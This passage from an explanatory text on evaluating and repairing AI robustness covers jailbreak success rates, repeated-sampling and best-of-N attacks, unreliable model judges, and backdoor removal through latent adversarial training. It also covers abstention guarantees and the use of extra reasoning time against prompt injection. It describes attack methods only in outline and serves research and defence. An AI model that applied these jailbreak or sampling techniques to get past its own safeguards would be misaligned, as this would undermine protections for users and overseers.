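Many testers instead report an attack success rate as a percentage. Chouldechova and colleagues treat this rate as an estimate of a probability that depends on the attacker's targets, the attack conditions, the definition of success and the number of tries per target. Comparing two rates makes sense only if they estimate comparable probabilities and the judge measures both accurately.

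In a comparison that was later re-examined, Yangsibo Huang and others reported that a new method got Llama 2 13B Chat to comply with 89% of a set of forbidden requests, compared with 31% for an established method. The new method collected 392 answers to each request, used a scoring model to pick the most promising one, and counted a success if the judge flagged that answer. The established method got one answer per request. A request that has a 1% chance of working on each try has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries, so the extra tries could account for much of the gap.

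The new method varied the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. When Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment on two sizes of Llama 2, a single try succeeded about 20% of the time under nearly all of these settings. With 49 tries per request, the success rate rose as the settings became more random. The same 20% average per try can lead to very different success rates over 49 tries. If 20 of 100 requests always work and the other 80 never do, the rate stays at 20%, but if every request works 20% of the time, practically all of them succeed at least once.

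Repeating an unaltered request is therefore a strong baseline. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 such requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, with highly random sampling, and the judge flagged at least one answer to 83% of them. Junjie Chu and others had tested 17 attack methods on the same model with about 50 tries each, and reported success rates of 88% for the best method and below 60% for most of the others. The two groups used different judges, so the comparison is rough. Anyone who proposes an attack should show that it beats the same number of tries with unaltered requests, just as a search over robot scenes should beat picking scenes at random.

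Some of the 160 requests were not harmful. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Ten were meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activity, but Chouldechova and colleagues found that answering would clearly break the rules for only one of them.

### An audit of model judges

A success rate also depends on the judge, which is now often a language model. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes an audit of how well such judges handle the answers that attacks produce. The researchers took 100 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and used them to attack four open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They used five attacks:

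- asking directly, many times
- adding an optimized string to the request
- optimizing the string with a judge's feedback as well
- having a second language model keep rewording the request
- best-of-N sampling, which makes up to 10,000 slightly altered attempts and keeps the answer that a judge rates most harmful

An automatic judge screened the answers, and people rated 6,642 of those it flagged as harmful, from 1 for a clear refusal to 5 for full compliance. (The paper's introduction gives 6,442 labels, but its two batches of 2,370 and 4,272 add up to 6,642.) The researchers counted a rating of 3 or more as harmful, which 1,437 answers, or 22%, received. The paper gives this share as 78%, but that must be a mistake, because it also reports that each higher rating was rarer than the one below it. People therefore judged nearly four in five of the flagged answers not harmful.

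The researchers then tested four other judges on 2,746 of these answers, half of them harmful, so guessing would score 50%. The paper gives the judges' average accuracy as 57% in its text and 53% in a caption, both close to guessing. Changing the cut-off between "harmful" and "harmless" would not have helped much. For one judge, the chance that it scored a random harmful answer above a random harmless one was between 48% and 64%, depending on the attack.

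Developers usually check a judge against human verdicts on answers more ordinary than those that attacks produce. Attacks can distort a model's writing, each target model has its own style, and subtle propaganda is harder to recognise than explicit violence. These effects also interact. When the researchers asked directly, without an attack, HarmBench's own judge was correct on as few as 45% of the answers from Llama-3.1-8B and up to 58% of those from a larger Gemma model.

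The near-chance result may understate these judges' accuracy on text in general, because the audit left out every answer that the screening judge had recognised as harmless. Suppose that a judge flags a tenth of all answers, and is right about 55% of those and 99% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is about 95%, which may help explain why earlier checks found high agreement with people. But a success rate counts the flagged answers, and this judge is wrong on about 45% of them. The researchers did not test any leading closed model as a judge, and such a model might do better.

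Using several judges did not solve the problem, because on some requests they agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. One judge correctly judged only 17% of the answers that the other three all got wrong. Keeping just the 41 requests that were easiest to judge raised average accuracy to 70%, but a test limited to those requests could miss subtler harms. Judges can also be attacked. In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) manipulated the verdicts of many model judges, and none of the eight defences they tried was best on every measure.

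### How repeated sampling collects false alarms

Suppose that a target model never gives a harmful answer, and that the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000. If the judge's errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in N answers is:

1 − 0.999^N

This probability is 9.5% for 100 answers, 63% for 1,000 and more than 99.99% for 10,000. A tester who made 10,000 attempts per request and counted any flagged answer as a success would report that the attack succeeded on almost every request, even against a perfectly safe model.

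Keeping the answer that the judge scores highest makes this worse, because the search selects for the judge's errors as well as for real harm. Optimizing against a reward model can lower quality for the same reason. In one comparison in the audit, best-of-N sampling had the highest reported success rate of all the attacks, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

### Correcting the rate

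The audit's correction uses the judge's precision, which is the share of its flagged answers that people confirm:

corrected rate = reported rate × precision

If the judge records a success on 80% of requests and its precision is 0.3, the corrected rate is 0.8 × 0.3 = 24%.

This leaves out failures that the judge missed, which the audit could not estimate because people read only flagged answers. They make little difference in this example. If the judge does better than guessing, real failures are more common among flagged requests than among all requests, so the true rate is below 30% and the missed failures add at most 6 points. They matter more when a system looks robust. Suppose the judge flags 10 of 100 requests and people confirm 9, but it misses real failures on a tenth of the other 90. The true rate is then 18%, twice the corrected rate of 9%.

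The judge's precision also has to be measured in the same unit as the success rate. In the audit, people rated single answers, but the success rates count requests. If the judge flags five answers to the same request and each has an independent 30% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one is harmful is 83%. The researchers therefore recommend collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first. But the judge may misread similar answers in the same way, so having a person read them is safer than relying on the calculated probability.

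Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a fuller correction that was originally developed for medical screening. Applied to attacks, it is:

true rate = (reported rate − F) / (S − F)

S is the share of real failures that the judge flags, and F is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags. If S is 90%, F is 30% and the reported rate is 48%, the true rate is (0.48 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 30%. The tester has to estimate S and F from human-labelled examples. With 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples, Lee and colleagues' formula gives a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either side of this 30%, no matter how many answers the judge scores.

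The correction becomes unreliable when the judge is close to guessing, because S − F is then near zero. If S − F is 0.1, an error of one percentage point in the reported rate becomes an error of ten points in the corrected rate. A tester whose judge performed as badly as those in the audit would be better off having people read the answers.

Comparing two models is even harder, because a judge may make different errors on each. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example from ordinary biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but one judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. The judge was barely better than guessing on Gemma's answers and much more accurate on Qwen's. Correcting both models' scores with the same estimates of the judge's error increased Gemma's apparent deficit to 33 points, with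 a confidence interval that excluded zero.

The choice of judge can change which model appears easier to attack. In results that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, attack success rates under a rule-based judge were 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Under a model judge, they were 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's errors separately for each model, and making a weaker claim when the judge is poor rather than choosing whichever correction gives the most favourable number.

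### Whether language models are harder to test

Rando and colleagues argue that adversarial problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate for language models than they were for images. They are hard to define because "harmful" has no formal meaning.

The problems are harder to solve for text because it changes a whole token at a time, so gradients are a poor guide to better attacks. Nobody can write the attacker's real goal as a loss function either, and people often find the best attacks. A defender therefore can't run a strong automatic attack against each new defence, or prove the kind of guarantee that exists for small changes to images. Developers instead train models on known attacks or add filters, and the first evaluations of several such defences overestimated their robustness.

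Evaluation is harder partly because a defence that uses a filter similar to the judge can get an almost perfect score, since both miss the same outputs. It is also difficult to measure whether a defended model is still useful when people use it for almost anything. Companies often update closed models without announcing it, so another laboratory may be unable to repeat a test.

Rando and colleagues also discuss four views that are more optimistic than their own. One is that the problems seem harder only because researchers have moved from toy versions to real security. They do not dispute that this aim is worthwhile, but they want researchers to state in each paper whether they are studying a real threat or seeking scientific understanding. A convincing demonstration of serious harm can be useful without a precise success rate, but scientific work needs a problem that others can measure.

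Rando and colleagues argue that it is hard to define or test whether a language model never gives out forbidden knowledge, because it can convey the same knowledge in many ways, including through answers that each look harmless. They are responding to the view that language models should be easier to defend because some outputs are forbidden in every context.

Some people think several layers of protection could make failures rare enough. Rando and colleagues accept that such layers protect users, but complicated and secret systems are hard for outsiders to test. Rando and colleagues also grant that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but say that worst-case security has barely improved and that most models still produce harmful output under attack.

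The paper's title denies that the field is making any progress, which goes further than this last reply. The audit strongly supports the part of the argument about evaluation, at least where a judge has to decide whether text is harmful. The argument is weaker for AI agents because, as Rando and colleagues acknowledge, testers can often measure directly whether an agent took a forbidden action, such as sending an email. The contest on planted instructions, for example, could rank models by attack success rate even though none of them was secure.

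### Signs that the attack was weak

A low success rate may reflect a poor attack instead of a good defence. A clear warning sign is what Gilmer and colleagues call hardness inversion, where a defence appears more robust against a stronger attacker. Suppose an attacker who can only send queries fools a classifier on 50% of images, and one who also has the weights fools it on 30%. The second attacker could ignore the weights and copy the first, so its true success rate is at least 50%. A gap of only a few images could be due to chance.

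A common cause is gradient masking, where a defence makes the gradients useless to an attacker without removing the failures. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) lists signs of it, including these:

- An attack that takes one step does better than one that takes many.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack.
- An attack with an unlimited perturbation budget still fails on some images.
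- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

A defence that shows none of these signs may still be vulnerable. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) describes a defence based on random noise that showed none of them but was vulnerable to an attack that accounted for the randomness when estimating gradients.

Some of these checks also work for tests that allow any input. Giving an attacker more tries, more knowledge or a wider choice of targets should never lower the best achievable success rate. The unlimited-budget check is less useful for a chatbot, because there might be no input that makes it produce a certain output. Carlini and colleagues suggest that testers try a new attack on a model they have deliberately broken, which serves the same purpose as planting a secret key.

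Carlini and colleagues put most weight on adaptive attacks, which the tester designs for the particular defence. Standard attacks with default settings suit older defences and may fail for reasons that an informed attacker could easily fix. They also recommend doubling the length of the search to see whether it finds more failures, and combining the results of different attacks input by input. If two attacks each succeed on a different half of the inputs, an attacker who can try both succeeds on all of them, but reporting either attack's average alone would give a success rate of only 50%.

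### A reporting checklist

Suppose a pharmacy wants to test a chatbot that answers questions about 200 medicines. The table shows what the pharmacy's report should contain, using invented results.

| Item | Invented test |
|---|---|
| Action space | Any text, up to 20 messages per conversation. No images and no access to the model's weights. |
| Failure definition | The chatbot tells a customer that an adult can safely take more than the maximum dose on the label. |
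| Judge and its measured error | A language model. It catches an estimated 84% of the medicines with a real failure and wrongly flags 12% of the others. |
| Search budget | 50 attack conversations for each medicine, or 10,000 in total. |
| Random baseline | 50 randomly chosen ordinary dosage questions for each medicine. Pharmacists confirm failures for 10 medicines (5%). |
| Adaptive effort | Two testers who know how the chatbot's dosage filter works spend 40 hours each revising the attack to get past it. |
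| Share of finds confirmed by people | The judge flags 60 medicines, and two pharmacists confirm 42 of them (70%). |
| Abstention rate | The chatbot declines to answer 12% of ordinary dosage questions and 71% of attack conversations. |

Based on the judge alone, the success rate would be 60 out of 200, or 30%. Multiplying by the precision of 70% gives 42 out of 200, or 21%. To look for missed failures, the pharmacists also read every attack conversation about 35 of the 140 medicines that the judge did not flag, and they find real failures for two. At that rate, the judge missed failures for about eight medicines in all, which brings the estimate to 50 out of 200, or 25%. Because the estimate of missed failures is based on only two finds, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to about 33%.

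The pharmacy can report that the attack produced confirmed failures for 21% of medicines, compared with 5% for ordinary questions. The chatbot also declines 12% of ordinary questions, which customers would notice. A new version could lower the attack's success rate just by declining more questions. If the pharmacy tests a new version, the pharmacists will have to read a fresh sample of its answers, because the judge may make different mistakes on them.

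## Repairing the system: training on failures and abstaining

The pharmacy now has a list of 42 medicines about which its chatbot gave dangerous advice. It can train the chatbot on those failures, have it decline more questions, or stop using it for dosage advice. Any of these may prevent the failures already found, but it is harder to tell whether a repair also covers failures nobody has found. The Go programs learned to beat the adversaries they had trained against and then lost to new ones. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that red teaming before a system's release regularly misses failures.

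### Training against changes that people cannot see

One way to prepare for unknown attacks is to train on a wider set of changes. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, tried to cover every change too subtle for a person to notice. They replaced the usual norm with a distance called LPIPS, which compares how a neural network responds to two images:

d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖

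Here φ(x) lists the network's internal activations for image x, rescaled so that large layers do not dominate, and the bars stand for the Euclidean norm. Perceptual adversarial training works like ordinary adversarial training, except that the attack must keep d(x, x′) ≤ ε instead of limiting the pixel changes.

To check the LPIPS distance against human vision, they showed people an original photo and an attacked copy for one second each and asked whether the two were the same. They tested seven kinds of attack at three strengths. The share of people who answered "different" correlated closely with the average distance (0.94, where 1 is perfect).

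This helps because a mild recolouring and a mild warp can look equally subtle but have very different norms. A norm limit large enough for both would also allow changes that ruin the picture, whereas LPIPS puts the two at similar distances. The table shows results on 100 ImageNet categories. The third column counts an image only if the model withstands all five attacks on it: maximum-norm, Euclidean, JPEG, warping and recolouring.

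| Training | Clean images | All five attacks | Strongest LPIPS attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Maximum norm | 81.7% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Euclidean norm | 75.3% | 12.3% | 0.5% |
| Perceptual | 72.6% | 32.5% | 2.4% |

Perceptual training did best against the five attacks without using any of them. On CIFAR-10, one version also beat a model trained on all the attacks in its test (27.8% against 21.4%) and took a quarter of the training time, but its accuracy on clean images was 12 points lower. Perceptual training hardly helped against the strongest attack under the same kind of limit used in its training, as the last column shows.

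The method also still has a perturbation budget, and Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge that a visible sticker can exceed it without changing the correct label. The perturbations they target are close to the indistinguishable class, for which Gilmer and colleagues could find no real attacker.

Later tests were less encouraging. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. Its scoring is similar to ImageNet-UA's, with 100 for matching a network trained on the attack being tested. In the ranking by lowest score, a variant of perceptual training came first with only 3.30, and perceptual training itself came second with 3.04. Every model did worse than random guessing under its worst attack. Training for longer raised the average score of perceptually trained models but reduced their lowest score.

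The distance measure has weaknesses too. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) examined whether changes too small to see could reverse which images a metric rates as alike, and *R-LPIPS* (2023) showed that LPIPS is vulnerable to adversarial examples. An invisible change that the metric rates as large lies outside the training budget.

Another approach, purification, cleans each image before it reaches the classifier. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) reports that purification works better against unseen kinds of attack than adversarial training, including the perceptual version. The paper proposes its own purification method, so this comparison is not neutral. It also reports that adversarial training works better against different attacks under the same norm limit.

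### Repairs that undo earlier repairs

A developer who cannot foresee every attack can retrain the model as each new attack appears. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) tested this on CIFAR-10 with four attacks, introduced one after another. The first four rows of the table show results for a single model, which at each stage was trained only on the newest attack.

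| Most recent training | Euclidean | Warping | Maximum norm | Recolouring | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 69.7% | 2.1% | 28.4% | 44.9% | 1.2% |
| Warping | 45.5% | 54.5% | 6.1% | 42.0% | 5.9% |
| Maximum norm | 70.5% | 11.2% | 41.6% | 63.5% | 7.7% |
| Recolouring | 66.5% | 3.9% | 29.6% | 69.0% | 2.5% |
| Improved method, after all four | 68.1% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 72.4% | 34.9% |

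Training on warps raised accuracy against them to 54.5%, but the next repair cut it to 11.2% and the one after that to 3.9%. A developer who tested each repair only against the attack it targeted would have recorded three successes, but the final model withstood all four attacks on only 2.5% of images.

The improved method kept mixing earlier attacks into the training, most often those the model handled worst. It also added a penalty for how far an attack could move the classifier's raw scores for each label. The researchers proved that the gap between a model's losses under two attacks is limited by how far each attack can move those scores, plus a term that shrinks as the sample grows. The whole sequence took 27 hours of training, while the best model trained from scratch on all four attacks took 61 hours and withstood all four on 37.4% of images. On two other datasets, training from scratch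 gave better results.

The penalty also helped against attacks the model had not yet been trained on. When the model had trained only on Euclidean attacks, the penalty raised its accuracy against warps from 2% to 48%, though accuracy on clean images fell by about two points and training took twice as long. This is some of the best evidence that a repair can work on failures outside its training set, but the effect was uneven. In a test with 12 attacks and a weaker penalty, the share of images on which the model withstood every attack rose from 0.1% to only 5.9%.

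### Attacking activations instead of inputs

All these methods need someone to find, or at least describe, the inputs that cause trouble. In latent adversarial training, the adversary changes the model's internal activations instead, so nobody has to produce a triggering input. Split the model into a part f, which turns an input into activations at some layer, and a part g, which turns those activations into an output. Ordinary adversarial training adds the change d to the input x, whereas latent adversarial training adds it to the activations f(x):

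minimise the average of [ the maximum of L(g(f(x) + d), y) over ‖d‖ ≤ ε ]

In the RSA-2048 example, this could let training remove the bad behaviour without anyone knowing the factors, as long as the model's check for them is not scrambled.

In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) tested the method on three tasks. They planted eight backdoors in each model, then trained it further on clean data with ordinary adversarial training, latent adversarial training or random changes to the activations. The further training did not use the backdoors' triggers.

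For ImageNet photographs, they tested the resulting models on 18 attacks they had kept out of training, taken from the benchmark of Kaufmann and colleagues. Each method trades accuracy on clean images against accuracy under attack, so they measured the area under a curve of the best trade-offs. Latent training improved this area by 68% more than ordinary adversarial training. The advantage was also 68% for backdoors triggered by a small patch, but only 1.5% for those triggered by something already in the photograph.

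The gains were smaller for text. On a classifier that detects descriptions of injuries, the advantage was about 1%. On a chatbot with 7 billion parameters, latent training removed the same backdoors better than ordinary adversarial training with one set of conversations and worse with another. With some settings, both methods made the backdoors more entrenched. Developers who do not know the trigger could not easily tell whether training had removed a backdoor or entrenched it.

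One drawback of letting an adversary change activations is that it can create internal states no real input produces. Suppose a layer stores a number and its square. Real inputs between 0 and 3 produce pairs such as (1, 1) and (3, 9), but an adversary could set the pair to (1, 9). Casper and colleagues kept every activation within the range seen in ordinary data, which would rule out (1, 20) but not (1, 9).

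They see this freedom as an advantage because it may let training reach failures whose triggers nobody can produce. That is reasonable for training, where an impossible state mainly wastes some effort and perhaps reduces accuracy. But a failure found by changing activations does not prove that any input causes it, so a tester should not count it in an attack success rate. The method also requires choosing a new budget, and Casper and colleagues say that the budget's size is hard to interpret and that results depend heavily on the layer.

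Later versions target particular kinds of harm. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024), the adversary pushes a language model's activations towards a chosen bad response, and the model learns to give a good one anyway. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) applies this to statements about personality, so that the model keeps rejecting undesirable traits under such attacks. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) reduces the computation required by updating only some of the model's parameters.

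When the adversary aims for a chosen response, the model again trains only against the kinds of bad behaviour that someone thought to include. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) make this criticism of earlier versions in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, and their adversary has no target response. It learns several changes at once and scores higher when they shift the model's later activations further and in more distinct directions. For example, two shifts of length 3 score 6 if they are at right angles, but only about 4.2 if they are identical. They report better resistance to jailbreaks on three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, without excessive refusals. Varied shifts inside one model may still not cover the range of things people try.

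### What abstention can guarantee

None of these training methods has a guarantee for arbitrary inputs. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) proves such a guarantee for a learner that may abstain and can see the unlabeled test inputs before deciding which to answer.

Suppose a vaccine is usable if its storage temperature lies between two unknown limits. In the training examples, it is usable at 3, 5 and 7 °C and unusable at 1 and 9 °C. The learner can answer "usable" from 3 to 7 and "unusable" at 1 and below or 9 and above, and abstain in the two gaps. Then no test temperature can make it give a wrong answer. More training examples shrink the gaps, so the learner rarely abstains on ordinary temperatures.

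Now suppose that every training example is unusable. The usable range could lie in any gap between examples, and a learner that abstained in every gap would answer almost nothing. The learner therefore uses the unlabelled test inputs to decide where to abstain. If hundreds of them fall in one gap, it abstains there and answers "unusable" everywhere else. The usable range fits inside a single gap, so if that gap holds only three test inputs, the learner makes at most three errors. If an adversary finds one mistake and repeats it a thousand times, those inputs all fall in the same gap, and the learner abstains there.

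The general result covers this sequence:

1. The learner trains a classifier on n labelled examples of ordinary inputs.
2. Someone draws n new ordinary inputs. An adversary who knows the data, the classifier and the learner's method replaces as many of them as it likes with any inputs at all.
3. The learner sees the resulting test inputs without labels and decides where to abstain.

With probability at least 1 − δ, two quantities are then both at most ε:

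- **Errors:** the share of the test inputs that the learner answers wrongly.
- **Rejections of normal inputs:** the share of the original ordinary inputs on which it would abstain.

ε = √[ (2d/n) × log₂(2n) ] + (1/n) × log₂(1/δ)

The VC dimension, d, measures how flexible the learner's set of possible rules is. It is the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible combination. For a range of temperatures, d is 2. With δ = 1%, the bound is 7.6% for 10,000 examples and 0.9% for a million.

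The learner's method, Rejectron, looks for another rule that agrees with its classifier on all the training data but disagrees on many test inputs. It abstains wherever the two disagree, then repeats the search until no such rule remains. The true rule is always a candidate, so if the classifier were still wrong on many test inputs, the search would have found the true rule and abstained on them. The method rarely rejects normal inputs because it never abstains on a training example.

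In an experiment on handwritten letters, an adversary took one misclassified image of each of eight letters and added 3,000 near-copies of each image to the test set. A leading abstaining classifier, trained without the test inputs, misclassified these copies. A simplified version of the new method, which trained a model to distinguish training images from test images, made few errors and rejected few normal letters.

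A deployed system may fail to meet the theorem's conditions in several ways:

- **The rule must be learnable and fixed.** The true rule has to be among those the learner considers, and it must not change after training. If even the best available rule is wrong on 1% of inputs, no method can guarantee to keep both quantities below 3.5%.
- **There must be enough data.** A large neural network can have a VC dimension in the millions. With d at one million, a bound of about 1% needs some 800 billion labelled examples and as many test inputs.
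- **The test inputs must arrive together.** A car cannot wait for a million more camera images before it decides whether to brake. A filter can review each day's uploads in a batch, but by then people may have seen the prohibited ones.
- **A small share of errors must be tolerable.** A bound of 0.9% on a million inputs allows 9,000 wrong answers. It does not rule out the single catastrophic failure that worries alignment researchers.

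The theorem also puts no fixed limit on how often the learner abstains on unfamiliar inputs. If every input is unfamiliar, the learner may abstain on all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that this could harm groups that the training data under-represents, and they say collecting better data is preferable where possible.

### More time to reason

A language model can also spend more computation on each answer. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested this at OpenAI on o1-preview and o1-mini, two early models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The researchers let the models reason for longer, without training them on the attacks.

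The benefit depended on whether the task had clear rules. In one group of tasks, the model had to solve a mathematics problem while an attacker tried to make it give a particular wrong answer. In another, it had to answer a question from a web page without obeying instructions the attacker had added. The success rate of most of these attacks fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer, although in some cases it rose at first.

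Results were different for requests that might help someone do harm. The attacker could often word these so that a helpful answer did not clearly break the rules. General advice about online privacy, for example, is useful both to a journalist and to someone hiding something dangerous. When an automated attacker could keep rewording the request, more reasoning made little difference. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the standard used to judge answers and the model's own policy. They compare the model to a judge and its policy to a law, since more time can help a judge apply a clear law but not decide what an unclear one should have said.

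The researchers also had 40 people attack o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without telling them which level they faced. The attackers looked for 20 successful prompts per level, and the researchers then tested each level on the 80 prompts found at the other four.

| Reasoning level | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
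| Success of prompts from other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

Reasoning roughly doubled the attackers' work, which is useful but far from complete protection. If every attempt at the highest level had the same 1 in 22.6 chance of working, a person who made 100 attempts would have a 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

Zaremba and colleagues list four requirements for a model to behave safely under attack: it can separate its instructions from other text, clear rules exist, it knows those rules, and it can apply them to unfamiliar cases. Their results concern only the last requirement.

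Follow-up work suggests that the benefit of extra reasoning time depends on what the attacker can see and how the model was trained. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found the same benefit in smaller open models, but when the attacker could see the intermediate reasoning, more computation made the models less robust. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra computation helps most when the attacked inputs resemble the training data, so models that are already robust gain the most. On this evidence, extra reasoning is more a supplement to adversarial training than a replacement for it.

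To save computation, some newer models reason in compressed lists of numbers instead of written steps. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied eight such models. In the text-only models, the compressed reasoning was brittle and highly sensitive to certain input patterns. In those that also handle images, it sometimes barely responded to changes in the input and had little influence on the answer. The gains from written reasoning therefore may not carry over to these models.

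### Choosing a repair and testing it

Before repairing the chatbot, the pharmacy should check that its rule is clear. If pharmacists disagree about whether a reply encourages an overdose, they need to rewrite the rule, because neither retraining the chatbot nor letting it reason longer will resolve their disagreement.

Retraining makes sense when the failures seem to share a cause, the pharmacy can produce many varied examples, and an occasional remaining failure would do limited harm. It might be suitable for wrong advice about a moisturiser, but it isn't suitable for wrong advice about a heart medicine, because one bad answer could kill someone.

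Abstaining works if a person can take over in time. The chatbot already declines 12% of ordinary dosage questions. If customers ask 1,000 a day and a pharmacist needs three minutes for each declined question, those questions take six hours of work a day. At a rate of 30%, they would take 15 hours. The chatbot also has to recognise which questions to decline, and an attacker can look for dangerous ones that it answers confidently.

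For the most dangerous medicines, the pharmacy could restrict the chatbot to replies that pharmacists have written, and use an ordinary program to block anything else. The chatbot might still pick the wrong reply, but it could not invent a dose. This protection does not depend on predicting what customers will type, but it makes the chatbot less helpful.

The pharmacy can also combine these measures. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues allow a defender a grace period after each new attack, during which the model may perform worse. If the pharmacy finds a dangerous failure, it could restrict the chatbot the same day, retrain it over the following weeks, and lift the restriction only if the retrained chatbot passes a test.

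That test has to include failures that the repair did not use. Suppose 30 of the 42 medicines are tablets and 12 are liquids. The pharmacy trains the chatbot on the tablet failures and holds back the liquid ones. If the new version gives safe answers about 29 of the 30 tablets but still fails on 10 of the 12 liquids, it has learned to handle the tablets without learning the general rule. The pharmacy can use the liquids for this test only once, because if it then changes the chatbot to fix those failures, they become training data.

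A new attack is the more demanding part of the test. Testers who know how the repair works should get as much time and as many conversations as before, and the pharmacists should judge the results by the same standard. The testers should also repeat the older attacks, in case this repair has undone a previous one, and check how often the chatbot declines ordinary questions. If they again find failures for about 40 medicines, the repair has failed, even if the chatbot now handles every conversation on the original list. If they find failures for only three, failures have become harder to find, and the pharmacy has to decide whether to accept the risk from those that remain or stop the chatbot from answering dosage questions.
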